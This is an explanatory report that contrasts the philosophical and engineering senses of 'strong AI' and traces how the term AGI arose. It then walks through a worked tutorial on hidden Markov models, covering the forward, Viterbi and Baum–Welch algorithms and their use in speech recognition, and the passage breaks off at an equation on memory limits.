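# What "strong AI" means, and how it differs from narrow tools such as hidden Markov models

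## Where the terms strong AI and narrow AI come from

A hidden Markov model (HMM) that transcribes speech is a narrow AI system because it does only the job it was built for. Strong AI would be a machine that could learn any job a person can, from keeping accounts to planning an experiment, and do it about as well.

Companies have sold narrow AI for decades, in products such as search engines and voice assistants. People disagree about whether strong AI exists yet or soon will, partly because the term has two meanings. It can mean a machine with the full range of human abilities, but in an older use from philosophy, the question is whether a computer running the right program has a mind. A machine could in principle have all those abilities without a mind, or have a mind and very few abilities, so an argument about one question may have no bearing on the other.

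An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer follows to turn an input into an output. A model is a mathematical description of some part of the world, such as the sounds of speech, that a program uses to make predictions or choices. Its parameters are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training adjusts those numbers until the model fits a set of examples, such as recordings paired with transcripts. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

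### Searle's thesis and the Chinese room

The philosophical use of "strong AI" began with the American philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) distinguished two views of what computer simulations of human thinking tell us about the mind. According to "weak" AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state their hypotheses precisely and test them rigorously. Searle had no objection to this view. According to "strong" AI, a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. It literally understands things, and its program therefore also explains how people understand them. In this report, "Searle's thesis" means the claim that such a computer has a mind, although Searle described that claim in order to argue against it.

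His example was the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The text doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but any reader knows that he didn't. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they stored an outline of what normally happens in restaurants. Some people in the field concluded that the machine understood the story.

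Searle's test was to imagine doing the program's work himself. The thought experiment, now famous as the Chinese room, runs as follows:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing.
2. He receives a second batch, together with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can follow the rules by looking only at the shapes of the symbols.
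3. He receives a third batch and more English rules, which tell him what Chinese symbols to hand back in response to the ones he has just received.
4. The people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program". Searle knows none of this.
5. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native Chinese speaker.

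The people outside also give Searle stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. From outside, his answers in both languages look equally good, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. With the Chinese, he has done everything that a computer running the program would do, so he concluded that the computer understands no more than he does. He put its understanding at zero, the same as that of his car and his adding machine, rather than partial, like his own understanding of German.

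The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarizes Searle's argument in three steps. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false. The entry also traces the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1948 described a "paper machine", a program written in plain language that a person carries out by hand. Someone working through Turing's chess program on paper need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols stand for chess moves.

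Most critics have disputed the step from the man to the machine. Those who make the systems reply, which Searle had heard at Berkeley, accept that the man in the room does not understand Chinese. They argue that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols, and that the whole system understands.

Searle answered by supposing that the man memorizes the rules and the symbols and does every calculation in his head. He can even leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle also considered whether the man might contain two subsystems, one for each language, but found them nothing alike. The English subsystem connects the word "hamburger" with hamburgers, while the Chinese one has only the rule that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".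 He thought the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding was that its answers would fool a native speaker, and the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because it works only if a man who memorizes the system becomes the system, and several philosophers deny that he does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole and Ned Block compare the case to multiple personality, with two distinct persons in one head. Cole imagines the people outside asking, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will not give Searle's height or breakfast. So if anyone understands the Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, and his failure to understand is not evidence that nobody does. Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany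 what a person is doing without affecting that person's own awareness. Tim Maudlin, by contrast, thinks Searle never adequately answered the point about a second mind.

Cole's objection seems to block the inference from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing here understands", but Cole would need a further argument to show that something in the room does understand. Other critics accept Searle's conclusion about the room but propose a different machine. They suggest that a computer in a robot body with cameras, microphones and arms could learn what a hamburger is much as a child does.

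Searle granted from the start that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's. He also accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does. He disputed the idea that running a program is enough to produce a mind, so one can accept his whole argument and still expect computers to match people at every intellectual task.

### Kurzweil's strong and narrow AI

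Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, used "strong AI" differently, to mean human-level intelligence in a machine, and contrasted it with narrow AI. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* defines narrow AI as AI that performs "a useful and specific function that once required human intelligence" at a human level or better (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*).

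The second half of that definition allows a narrow system to be far better than any human at its task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, was narrow because it could not use its skill outside chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car could not make a legal move on a chessboard shown to its camera. Kurzweil thought that narrow systems would gradually broaden until they reached the human range, but one can use his two terms without accepting that forecast.

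Searle applied "strong" and "weak" to claims about computers, while Kurzweil applied "strong" and "narrow" to the computers themselves. In *Against Strong AI*, Tim Tyler, a critic of the term, attributes the shift to a misunderstanding. He suggests that onlookers heard believers in machine intelligence talk about "strong" and sceptics about "weak", and took the words to describe how capable the machines were. The new meaning made just enough sense to catch on. This explanation is a guess, but a plausible one, since "strong" does suggest power to someone who hasn't read Searle.

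The older meaning is still in use. A 2024 copy of Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence* lists "strong AI" as another name for a machine with general abilities, but notes that some academic writers reserve the term for programs that are sentient or conscious. "Weak AI" is also ambiguous, since some writers use it for a system that can solve only one specific problem and others for any program without a mind.

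Confusing the two senses can make people seem to disagree when they don't. A philosopher who calls strong AI impossible and an engineer who expects it within ten years may both be right, if the philosopher means Searle's thesis and the engineer means a machine of Kurzweil's kind. Wikipedia's *Weak AI* reports Antonio Lieto's argument that current AI research fits weak AI in Searle's sense, because a researcher can use an artificial model to understand the mind without pretending that the model is one. Someone could consistently agree with Lieto and still try to build strong AI in Kurzweil's sense.

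### How "artificial general intelligence" got its name

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, disliked Kurzweil's terms and looked for another. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel (2011) gives two reasons for preferring "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to alternatives such as "strong AI". First, the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", and he thought calling existing systems weak needlessly insulted the people who had made them. Deep Blue, for example, is a strong chess player. Kurzweil had avoided this problem by pairing "strong" with "narrow", which Goertzel found awkward. Second, philosophers already used "strong AI" in Searle's specific sense.

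Goertzel's summary of that meaning is looser than the original. He describes it as the hypothesis that if an intelligent system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it has one. This rule for judging from behavior is closer to Turing's 1950 proposal that we should count a computer as intelligent if it can pass for a human in conversation. Searle defined strong AI as the claim that having the right program is enough for having a mind. The difference doesn't affect the complaint, since on either reading the philosophers' term is about minds and Kurzweil's is about ability.

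By Goertzel's account, the new name came from a search for a book title. In about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel thought their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for ideas. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but liked the alternatives less. The book came out under that title in 2005, and he began using the phrase more widely. He also kept using the older term for a while. *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), his defense of Kurzweil against the critic Drew McDermott, has both "Strong AI" and "AGI" among its keywords.

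A few years after choosing the title, Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, had written about the military dangers of new technology for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines atom by atom. *Nanotechnology and International Security* used the phrase in its abstract and defined it in the text. Gubrud meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and be used in almost any part of industrial or military work that would otherwise need human intelligence. His examples included running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analyzing intelligence data and planning a battle.

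Gubrud added that such systems need not copy the human brain and "do not have to be 'conscious'". He cared about whether they could replace people in those tasks. So in the earliest use of the term that Goertzel knows of, AGI already meant a level of ability, whether or not the system had a mind.

Goertzel sees faults in all three words. "Artificial" suggests a tool, and he does not think of AGI as only a tool. No real system is totally general, because every one will be better at some problems than at others. Nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is, and a paper Legg helped write collected more than 70 definitions. The phrase's advantage was its link to the familiar term "AI" and to the "g factor", the general mental ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests.

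The timing also helped. Pei Wang notes in his overview *Artificial General Intelligence* that "human-level AI" and similar topics were becoming less taboo after several decades, though they were still far from popular. Today the large laboratories use the term AGI freely. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2025 statement in which Google DeepMind describes AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. This is what Kurzweil called strong AI, although writers differ on how capable a system must be to qualify.

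### Mind and generality as separate questions

A system can have a mind or not, and its abilities can be narrow or broad. Each of the four combinations has at least one example, real or imaginary.

| | Has a mind | Has no mind |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | A human adult; a hypothetical machine with a mind and human-level abilities | A hypothetical AGI of Gubrud's kind that runs factories and plans battles without being conscious |
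| **Narrow** | A hypothetical robot with a dog's level of consciousness that can only herd sheep | An HMM that transcribes speech; an adding machine |

The sheep-herding robot adapts a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which mentions a robot that might have dog-level consciousness, desires and beliefs without understanding human language. If that robot could only herd sheep, it would have a mind in a fairly rich sense but be as narrow as Deep Blue. Anyone who used "strong AI" for both meanings would have to call it strong and narrow at once.

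The top right cell is the controversial one. Searle's argument allows for machines in it. On his view, extending his rule book from restaurant stories to every subject and every kind of office work would still produce no understanding. Kurzweil thinks the cell is empty, at least for language. In his reply to Searle, he wrote that a system with the apparent capacity to understand Chinese "would have to, indeed, understand Chinese". If he is right, a sufficiently general machine will always have a mind.

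The two terms would still have different meanings. Kurzweil would have shown that having one property leads to having the other. That would be a discovery about minds, and he would need two separate ideas to state it. Until somebody settles the matter, we cannot tell which category a machine belongs in just from knowing that it can do many things.

"Mind" is also a looser word than the table suggests, and a more careful table would give each of its meanings a separate column. Searle's original argument was about understanding. Thirty years later he described its conclusion in terms of consciousness and intentionality, which is philosophers' word for the way a thought or desire is *about* something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the 1980 argument does not directly support this shift, since someone could hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness.

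### Why writers on the singularity set the mind aside

A technological singularity is a transformation so fast and deep that people living before it cannot foresee what follows. Writers usually expect it to come from AI systems that improve AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good described this idea in 1965, and the writer Vernor Vinge helped popularize it in 1993.

The people who make this argument rarely take a position on machine minds, because each round of improvement needs only a working design. A better computer chip or training algorithm works whether or not the machine that designed it understood it in Searle's sense, just as the answers from the Chinese room are good even though the man inside cannot read them.

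The advantages Gubrud expected machines to have all concern speed, number or skill. They would work without tiring or taking breaks. People could make as many copies as manufacturing capacity allowed, without having to educate each one for 20 years. He noted that the active parts of electronic computers already pass signals a million times faster than neurons do. He then described AI systems that would work as engineers and help improve themselves.

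Later writers follow the same pattern. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) review the evidence on three claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would then have a good chance of following, and that the result could destroy everything we value if nobody controlled it. None of these claims refers to a conscious machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and explicitly leaves open whether such an intellect "is conscious and has subjective experiences" (quoted in Vinding, *Consciousness*).

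Even if the Chinese room argument succeeds completely, it is not an objection to a singularity. A critic would have to add that some of the abilities needed for a singularity depend on having a mind, so a machine without one would get stuck. That may be true, and no one has disproved it. But such a machine would be failing at some task, perhaps original research, and researchers could discover the failure by giving it the task, without first knowing whether it was conscious.

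Whether a machine has a mind does matter for other purposes, above all for deciding whether it can suffer and whether people owe it anything. But a forecaster trying to work out when machines will be able to do research needs to know how far a system's abilities extend beyond the job its builders intended.

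## How a hidden Markov model works

A hidden Markov model describes a process that we cannot observe directly but that produces signals we can observe. It is a good example of narrow AI because we can inspect all of it. It consists of a list of states, a few tables of probabilities and some procedures for using them, and a person can run a small one with pencil and paper.

### The parts and the two assumptions

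Suppose a program has to detect when somebody in a recording is talking. At each step, the microphone registers one of two signals, quiet (q) or loud (l). The hidden state is either silence (S) or voice (V). The signals only roughly indicate the state, because a speaker may mumble, or a door may slam while nobody is talking.

An HMM for this job has four parts:

- a set of N hidden states, where N is 2 in this example;
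- starting probabilities, π, one for each state;
- a transition table, A, whose entry A(i, j) is the probability that state j comes next if the present state is i;
- an emission table, B, whose entry B(j, o) is the probability that state j produces the signal o.

The example uses these numbers:

| State | Start | Next state S | Next state V | Emits quiet | Emits loud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (silence) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
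| V (voice) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Silence and voice both usually continue, and silence is usually quiet while voice is usually loud. In each row, the two transition probabilities add up to 1, and so do the two emission probabilities.

The model also rests on two assumptions, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, state as equations. If xₜ is the state at step t, oₜ is the signal at step t, and the vertical bar means "given", they are:

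P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁)

P(oₜ | all the states and all the other signals) = P(oₜ | xₜ)

Under the first equation, called the Markov assumption, the next state depends only on the present one. Someone who is talking now has a 0.7 chance of still talking at the next step, whether they began a moment ago or an hour ago. A model can instead base the next state on the last two or three states, but its memory is still finite, as Stamp (2004) notes in *A Revealing Introduction to Hidden Markov Models*.

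The second equation makes each signal depend only on the state that emits it. If we know that the person is talking now, learning that the last moment was loud doesn't help us predict how loud this one will be. Loud signals still tend to come in runs, but only because voice tends to continue and is usually loud.

Neither assumption is quite true of real speech, since people run out of breath and stay angry. But together they make the arithmetic easy. The joint probability of a sequence of states and a sequence of signals is just a product, with one starting probability, one transition for each change of step and one emission for each signal. Suppose the microphone registers quiet, loud, loud. The probability that the states are S, V, V and that they produce those signals is:

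0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.04032

Jurafsky and Martin divide the work into three problems, each with its own algorithm. They take this division from an influential 1989 tutorial by the engineer Lawrence Rabiner. Likelihood means finding how probable the signals are under the model. Decoding means finding the best sequence of hidden states, and learning means finding the tables.

### The forward algorithm: how probable are the signals?

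The probability a model gives the signals measures how well it fits them, so it can be used to choose between models. In Stamp's example, one HMM is trained on recordings of the word "yes" and another on recordings of "no". A program can then pick the model that gives an unknown word the higher probability.

Since nobody knows which states produced quiet, loud, loud, we have to allow for all of them. With two states and three steps there are eight possible paths:

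| Path | Joint probability with q, l, l | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| S, S, S | 0.00288 | 3.4% |
| S, S, V | 0.00576 | 6.8% |
| S, V, S | 0.00216 | 2.5% |
| S, V, V | 0.04032 | 47.5% |
| V, S, S | 0.00024 | 0.3% |
| V, S, V | 0.00048 | 0.6% |
| V, V, S | 0.00168 | 2.0% |
| V, V, V | 0.03136 | 36.9% |

The eight probabilities add up to 0.08488, which is the answer. Listing every path works here only because the recording is short, since each extra signal doubles the number of paths.

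The forward algorithm reaches the same total without listing any paths. By the Markov assumption, two paths that have reached the same state have the same prospects from then on, however they got there. The algorithm can therefore merge them into a single number. It calls this number αₜ(j), the probability of hearing the first t signals and being in state j at step t. For quiet, loud, loud it goes as follows:

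1. The first signal is quiet. Multiply each starting probability by the chance that the state emits quiet. This gives α₁(S) = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and α₁(V) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.
2. The second signal is loud. For each state, add up the ways of arriving there and multiply by the chance that it emits loud. This gives α₂(S) = (0.45 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.3) × 0.1 = 0.039 and α₂(V) = (0.45 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.7) × 0.8 = 0.128.
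3. The third signal is loud as well, so do the same again. This gives α₃(S) = (0.039 × 0.8 + 0.128 × 0.3) × 0.1 = 0.00696 and α₃(V) = (0.039 × 0.2 + 0.128 × 0.7) × 0.8 = 0.07792.
4. Add the last two numbers: 0.00696 + 0.07792 = 0.08488.

The general rule for every step after the first is:

αₜ(j) = [Σᵢ αₜ₋₁(i) × A(i, j)] × B(j, oₜ)

We can also use the last pair of numbers to calculate the probability that the person is talking at the end, which is 0.07792 / 0.08488, or about 0.918. The same division at the earlier steps gives 0.182 after the first signal and 0.766 after the second, so a device could update its estimate as the sound came in.

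At each step, the forward algorithm calculates one number for each of the N states, using all N numbers from the previous step. That takes about N² operations per step, or N²T for a recording of T signals, whereas the number of possible paths is Nᵀ. The algorithm saves little work on the three signals here. With two states and 100 signals, however, it needs about 400 operations, while there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ paths.

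For a long recording, the product of many probabilities becomes too small for a computer to store, so Stamp's program rescales the numbers at every step and keeps the logarithm of the total.

### The Viterbi algorithm: which states are the best explanation?

The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable path. It follows the same steps as the forward algorithm, but keeps only the most probable path to each state instead of adding up the probabilities of all the paths to it. It also records the previous state on the path it keeps.

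The first step is unchanged, with 0.45 for S and 0.10 for V. The remaining steps are:

| Signal | State | Arriving from S | Arriving from V | Best previous state | Times emission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, loud | S | 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 | 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03 | S | 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.036 |
| Second, loud | V | 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09 | 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.07 | S | 0.09 × 0.8 = 0.072 |
| Third, loud | S | 0.036 × 0.8 = 0.0288 | 0.072 × 0.3 = 0.0216 | S | 0.0288 × 0.1 = 0.00288 |
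| Third, loud | V | 0.036 × 0.2 = 0.0072 | 0.072 × 0.7 = 0.0504 | V | 0.0504 × 0.8 = 0.04032 |

The larger of the two final numbers is 0.04032, for V. We recover the path by reading the records backwards. The best way to reach V at the third step was from V at the second, and the best way to reach that was from S at the first. The best path is therefore S, V, V, and its joint probability matches the one in the list of eight. This method again takes about N²T operations.

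The most likely path, S, V, V, has only 47.5% of the total probability, so it is slightly more likely than not to contain an error. The next most likely path, V, V, V, has 36.9%. The two differ only at the first moment, when a quiet signal could have been silence or the soft start of a word.

"Best" can also mean choosing the more probable state for each year separately. In Stamp's example, the hidden states are hot and cold years in the distant past, and the signals are the widths of tree rings. The most probable path over four years is cold, cold, cold, hot, but taken separately, the second year is more likely to be hot, with a probability of about 0.52. Viterbi is the right method when the goal is to get the whole sequence correct. Choosing year by year is better for getting as many individual years right as possible, but it can produce a sequence that the transition table does not allow.

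### Baum–Welch training: where do the tables come from?

If somebody had labeled every moment of many recordings as silence or voice, a program could get the numbers in the tables by counting. To fill in A(S, V), for example, it would count how often silence came right before voice and divide by the number of times silence came right before either silence or voice.

Usually nobody has labeled the states. The Baum–Welch algorithm gets around this by using a rough model to estimate the missing labels, and then using the estimates to improve the model:

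1. Fill the tables with a first guess.
2. Use the current tables to estimate how probable each state, and each move between states, was at every step.
3. Treat these probabilities as fractional counts, and recompute the tables from them by division.
4. Go back to the second step, and stop when the probability of the signals no longer rises by a worthwhile amount.

One round on the signals quiet, loud, loud gives an example of a fractional count. The four paths that begin in silence hold 60.2% of the total probability, so the first moment counts as 0.602 of a moment of silence and 0.398 of a moment of voice. After the first signal alone, the probability of silence at that moment was 0.818, but the two loud signals that followed made it more likely that the person was already talking.

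A real program can't get these figures from a list of paths, so it makes a second pass from the end of the recording to the beginning. This backward pass computes βₜ(j), the probability of all the later signals given state j at step t. The program then multiplies the forward and backward numbers for a state and divides by the probability of the whole sequence to get the probability of that state given all the signals. For silence at the first step, β₁(S) is 0.1136, so the probability is 0.45 × 0.1136 / 0.08488 = 0.602, as before.

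Similar sums give silence a probability of 0.11 at the second moment and 0.08 at the third. Adding the 0.60 from the first moment, when the signal was quiet, gives a total of about 0.79. The new probability that silence emits quiet is therefore 0.60 / 0.79, or about 0.76, down from 0.9 in the old table. The chance of going from silence to voice rises from 0.2 to about 0.81, because any silence in this tiny recording probably changed to voice at once. Replacing all the entries in this way raises the probability of quiet, loud, loud from 0.085 to about 0.30.

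Three signals are far too few to learn from. Tables that always start in silence, switch to voice and stay there would give this sequence a probability of 1 but would be useless for any other recording. Training needs a sequence long enough for chance patterns to average out.

Even with plenty of signals, Baum–Welch may not find the best tables. It improves the fit step by step from its starting values and can stop at a local optimum, where no small change improves the fit although a very different set of tables would fit better. Jurafsky and Martin say the starting values matter a great deal in practice, so people often help the algorithm, for example by fixing by hand which transitions are possible.

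An especially bad first guess is one that makes all the states exactly alike. Every signal then counts equally toward each state, so the states stay alike after every round. Stamp therefore starts with numbers that are nearly equal but slightly random.

### Vowels and consonants

In a classic experiment published in 1980, R. L. Cave and L. P. Neuwirth showed how much this procedure can find without labels, using the letters of ordinary English text as the signals. Stamp repeated the experiment with the first 50,000 characters of the Brown Corpus, a large collection of American English. He removed punctuation and numbers and put everything in lower case, which left 26 letters and the space between words.

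Stamp gave the model two hidden states and no information about what they stood for. At the start, each state was about equally likely to stay or switch, and each emitted all 27 symbols with a probability of roughly 1/27. He then ran 100 rounds of Baum–Welch. These are some of the emission probabilities he ended up with:

| Symbol | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| space | 0.332 | 0.013 |
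| e | 0.214 | 0.000 |
| a | 0.138 | 0.001 |
| o | 0.132 | 0.000 |
| i | 0.123 | 0.000 |
| u | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| t | 0.011 | 0.144 |
| n | 0.000 | 0.115 |
| s | 0.000 | 0.110 |
| r | 0.000 | 0.102 |
| y | 0.000 | 0.026 |

The first state had come to represent the vowels and the second the consonants. The five vowels and the space made up more than 98% of what the first state emitted. In the transition table, the first state now led to the second 74% of the time, and the second led back to the first 72% of the time.

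This alternation allowed the model to separate the two groups even though no letter is marked as a vowel. Vowels tend to have consonants on either side, so tables that put the vowels in one state and most of the consonants in the other give the text a higher probability, and Baum–Welch moves toward them. The alternation also suggests why the space ended up with the vowels, since English words often begin and end with consonants. We call the first state "vowel", but "whatever tends to come between consonants" would be more exact.

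The model had discovered something real about English, but this did little to improve its predictions of the next letter, which remained very poor. The log probabilities Stamp reports for the whole text work out to an average probability of about 1 in 27 per character before training and 1 in 16 after. Most of this improvement comes from learning which letters are common. Based on the letter frequencies in the final tables, a model with no hidden states would average about 1 in 17.

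People, not the model, decided to use two states and single characters as signals, and recognized the result as vowels and consonants. Cave and Neuwirth also tried other numbers of states and could interpret the results with as many as 12.

### Origins, relatives and present uses

In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov used what we now call a Markov chain to predict whether the next letter in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* would be a vowel or a consonant. His states were visible, since anyone can see which of the two a letter is. Leonard Baum and his colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton worked out the theory for hidden states in the late 1960s. Andrew Viterbi published his algorithm in 1967 for use in information theory, and researchers in speech processing, molecular biology and computer science independently developed versions of it.

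Rabiner recalls in *First-Hand:The Hidden Markov Model* that two research groups used hidden Markov models for speech during the 1970s, but few others knew of the method until 1980, when the Institute invited a selected group of researchers to a series of lectures. Some of them were from Bell Labs, and they passed the method on to Rabiner there. It spread quickly after his 1989 tutorial, and by the early 1990s it was the preferred method for speech recognition. Rabiner thinks the tutorial succeeded because it was written so that people could use the method straight away, and because the method turned out to fit many other problems.

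An HMM is a kind of Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows in which the probabilities for each variable depend only on the variables whose arrows point to it. In an HMM, an arrow runs from each hidden state to the next, and another runs from each state to its signal. The missing arrows represent the two assumptions. For example, no arrow runs from the first state to the third because the first can affect the third only through the second.

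An HMM is a dynamic Bayesian network, a network whose variables change over time, with a single state variable. According to *Dynamic Bayesian Networks (DBNs)*, an HMM is the better choice when one thing passes through a series of states, while the general form is more efficient when there are many loosely connected variables. To track ten on/off switches, for example, an HMM has to treat every combination as a separate state, which makes 1,024 states and a transition table with more than a million entries. If the switches hardly affect one another, a network with one variable per switch can use far fewer numbers.

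HMMs are still used to find genes. The signals are the letters of a DNA sequence, and the hidden states are the kinds of region a letter can belong to, such as a stretch coding for part of a protein, a gap inside a gene or the DNA between genes. The transition table can give a probability of zero to any order of regions that never occurs in a real gene.

For years, programs such as AUGUSTUS predicted genes with an HMM alone. Newer ones combine it with a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations whose parameters are learned in training. *Accurate ab initio gene prediction in eukaryotes with Tiberius in multiple clades* (Gabriel, Brůna and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, Tiberius, which includes an HMM as one of its layers. Its developers have used it on 2,948 vertebrate genome assemblies, containing nearly 6 trillion letters of DNA.

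Gabriel and colleagues tested Tiberius on 33 species and found that it identified genes more accurately than two other neural-network programs, Helixer and ANNEVO. They developed Tiberius themselves, but they kept the test species out of its training data, while Helixer had trained or tuned on 17 of them. BRAKER3, a slower program, was still better overall at getting whole genes right, but it also needs evidence from RNA and known proteins, whereas Tiberius needs only the DNA sequence.

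## What keeps a hidden Markov model narrow

Stamp's vowel experiment needed two hidden states. The speech recognizers of the 1990s and 2000s used the same mathematics with thousands of states. The better ones could take dictation from people whose voices were not in the training recordings, but none could do anything else. We can see why by following a recording through such a system and noting which parts engineers supplied and which came from data.

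### From sound wave to text

Gales and Young (2008), in *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition*, describe the standard design. The system has to find the sequence of words, w, that is most probable given the sound, Y. Calculating that directly is difficult, so the system uses Bayes' rule and looks instead for the w with the highest value of:

p(Y | w) × P(w)

An acoustic model gives p(Y | w), the probability of the sound Y if someone said the words w, and a language model gives P(w), the probability that someone would say those words. "The stuffy nose" and "the stuff he knows" sound almost alike, so the choice between them depends mainly on the language model.

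The program begins by turning the sound into signals that an HMM can use. Every 10 milliseconds it takes a slice about 25 milliseconds long and measures the energy in around 20 frequency bands, spaced unevenly to imitate the human ear. Further arithmetic turns each slice into a list of about 40 numbers, called acoustic features. In the basic design, engineers worked out this whole stage by hand, and training does not alter it. They included numbers for how fast each measurement is changing because an HMM treats each slice as unrelated to its neighbors once the state is known, which is badly wrong for speech.

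The next stage concerns phones, the basic sounds of a language. English has about 40, and "bat" contains three of them. Each phone gets its own small HMM, usually with three states that follow one another in order. Each state now emits a list of numbers instead of "quiet" or "loud", so a set of bell curves replaces the emission table. Engineers chose the phones, the three states, their order and the bell curves. Baum–Welch then used its forward and backward passes to estimate the transition probabilities and the center and width of every curve from the training data. The recordings had word transcripts that didn't mark when each sound began, so the algorithm also had to estimate the timing.

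One model per phone was not enough. "Mood" and "cool" are transcribed with the same vowel, but the consonants around it change how it sounds. Engineers therefore gave each phone a separate model for every possible pair of neighbors. With 40 phones that makes 64,000 models, and many of the combinations hardly ever occur in the recordings, so the program pools similar states until between 1,000 and 10,000 remain. It sorts them with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sound on the left is nasal. People wrote the questions, and the program picks the ones that most improve the fit to the data.

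A pronunciation dictionary then lists the phones in each word. People supplied this dictionary, and a word missing from it can't appear in the transcript, however clearly someone says it.

The language model is usually an N-gram model, in which the probability of each word depends only on the N−1 words before it. N is typically between 2 and 4. Training is mostly counting. If N is 3, and "cup of" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text and "cup of tea" occurs 300 times, the probability of "tea" after "cup of" is 0.3. Many sensible phrases never occur even in a large collection, so the program moves a little probability from the phrases it has counted to those it hasn't. Engineers choose N and the rule for moving probability, while the counts come from data.

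Finally, the system chains these pieces into one very large HMM and searches it for the best path with a version of the Viterbi algorithm, dropping unlikely paths to save time. Engineers had to step in here too, because in practice the acoustic model and the language model don't balance properly. They multiply the logarithm of the language model's probability by a constant, typically between 8 and 20, which they find by trial.

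### What training cannot change

Training data determines most of the numbers in a recognizer like this, but people chose its structure. Baum–Welch cannot add a state, start using a new kind of signal, or allow a transition whose probability the engineers set to zero. It calculates each new transition probability by multiplying the old one by other quantities, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero.

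People also choose the training objective. Ordinary training makes the recordings as probable as possible under the model, which is not quite the same as minimizing mistakes in the transcript. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) note in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* that recognizers become more accurate when they are trained a second time with an objective closer to the error rate. Researchers took some time to discover this, and nothing in the original algorithm could have prompted the change.

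An HMM also takes no actions. Likelihood, decoding and learning all take signals that have already arrived and return a probability, a list of labels or a new set of tables. The transition table describes how an outside process changes on its own and has no entry for actions the program might take. If somebody says "lights off" to a voice assistant, the recognizer outputs those two words, and a separate program has to operate the switch.

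A related model, the partially observable Markov decision process, adds actions. The next state depends on the action as well as on the present state, and a reward function scores the results, so a program can work out which actions lead to the highest reward. But a person still has to write the list of possible actions and the reward function, which sets the program's goal.

### A general method and a general system

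The letter model from the previous section accepts the letters a to z and the space. DNA sequences use the letters a, c, g and t, so we could feed it a gene without changing the model. It would mark every *a* as a vowel and the other letters as consonants. Nothing it had learned about English would help, and it has no way to detect that the input is no longer English.

The Baum–Welch algorithm that trains an HMM on speech can also train one on DNA. *Factorial Hidden Markov Models* (Ghahramani and Jordan, 1997) names speech recognition and molecular biology as the two areas where HMMs were already in wide use. Although the training method is very general, every system it produces is narrow.

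To go from a hidden Markov model that recognizes speech to one that finds genes, people have to choose new signals and states, collect new data and train a new model from the start. The method's range of uses therefore depends on the people who adapt it as well as on the method. A general system would take on the new task itself, as an accountant can learn to read a weather map. Strong AI is a claim about systems, so a method's many successful uses are not evidence of it, just as the many uses of linear regression do not make it strong AI.

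Some of what a hidden Markov model learns can carry over to tasks that share the same kind of signal. Gales and Young devote a chapter to techniques for adjusting a trained speech recognizer to a new speaker or room, which takes far less data than training a new one. The adjusted recognizer is still limited to the same words in the same language.

### The memory limit

Because of the Markov assumption, an HMM has only its present state to remember the past with. A state with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In symbols:

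I(past; future) ≤ H(xₜ) ≤ log₂ N

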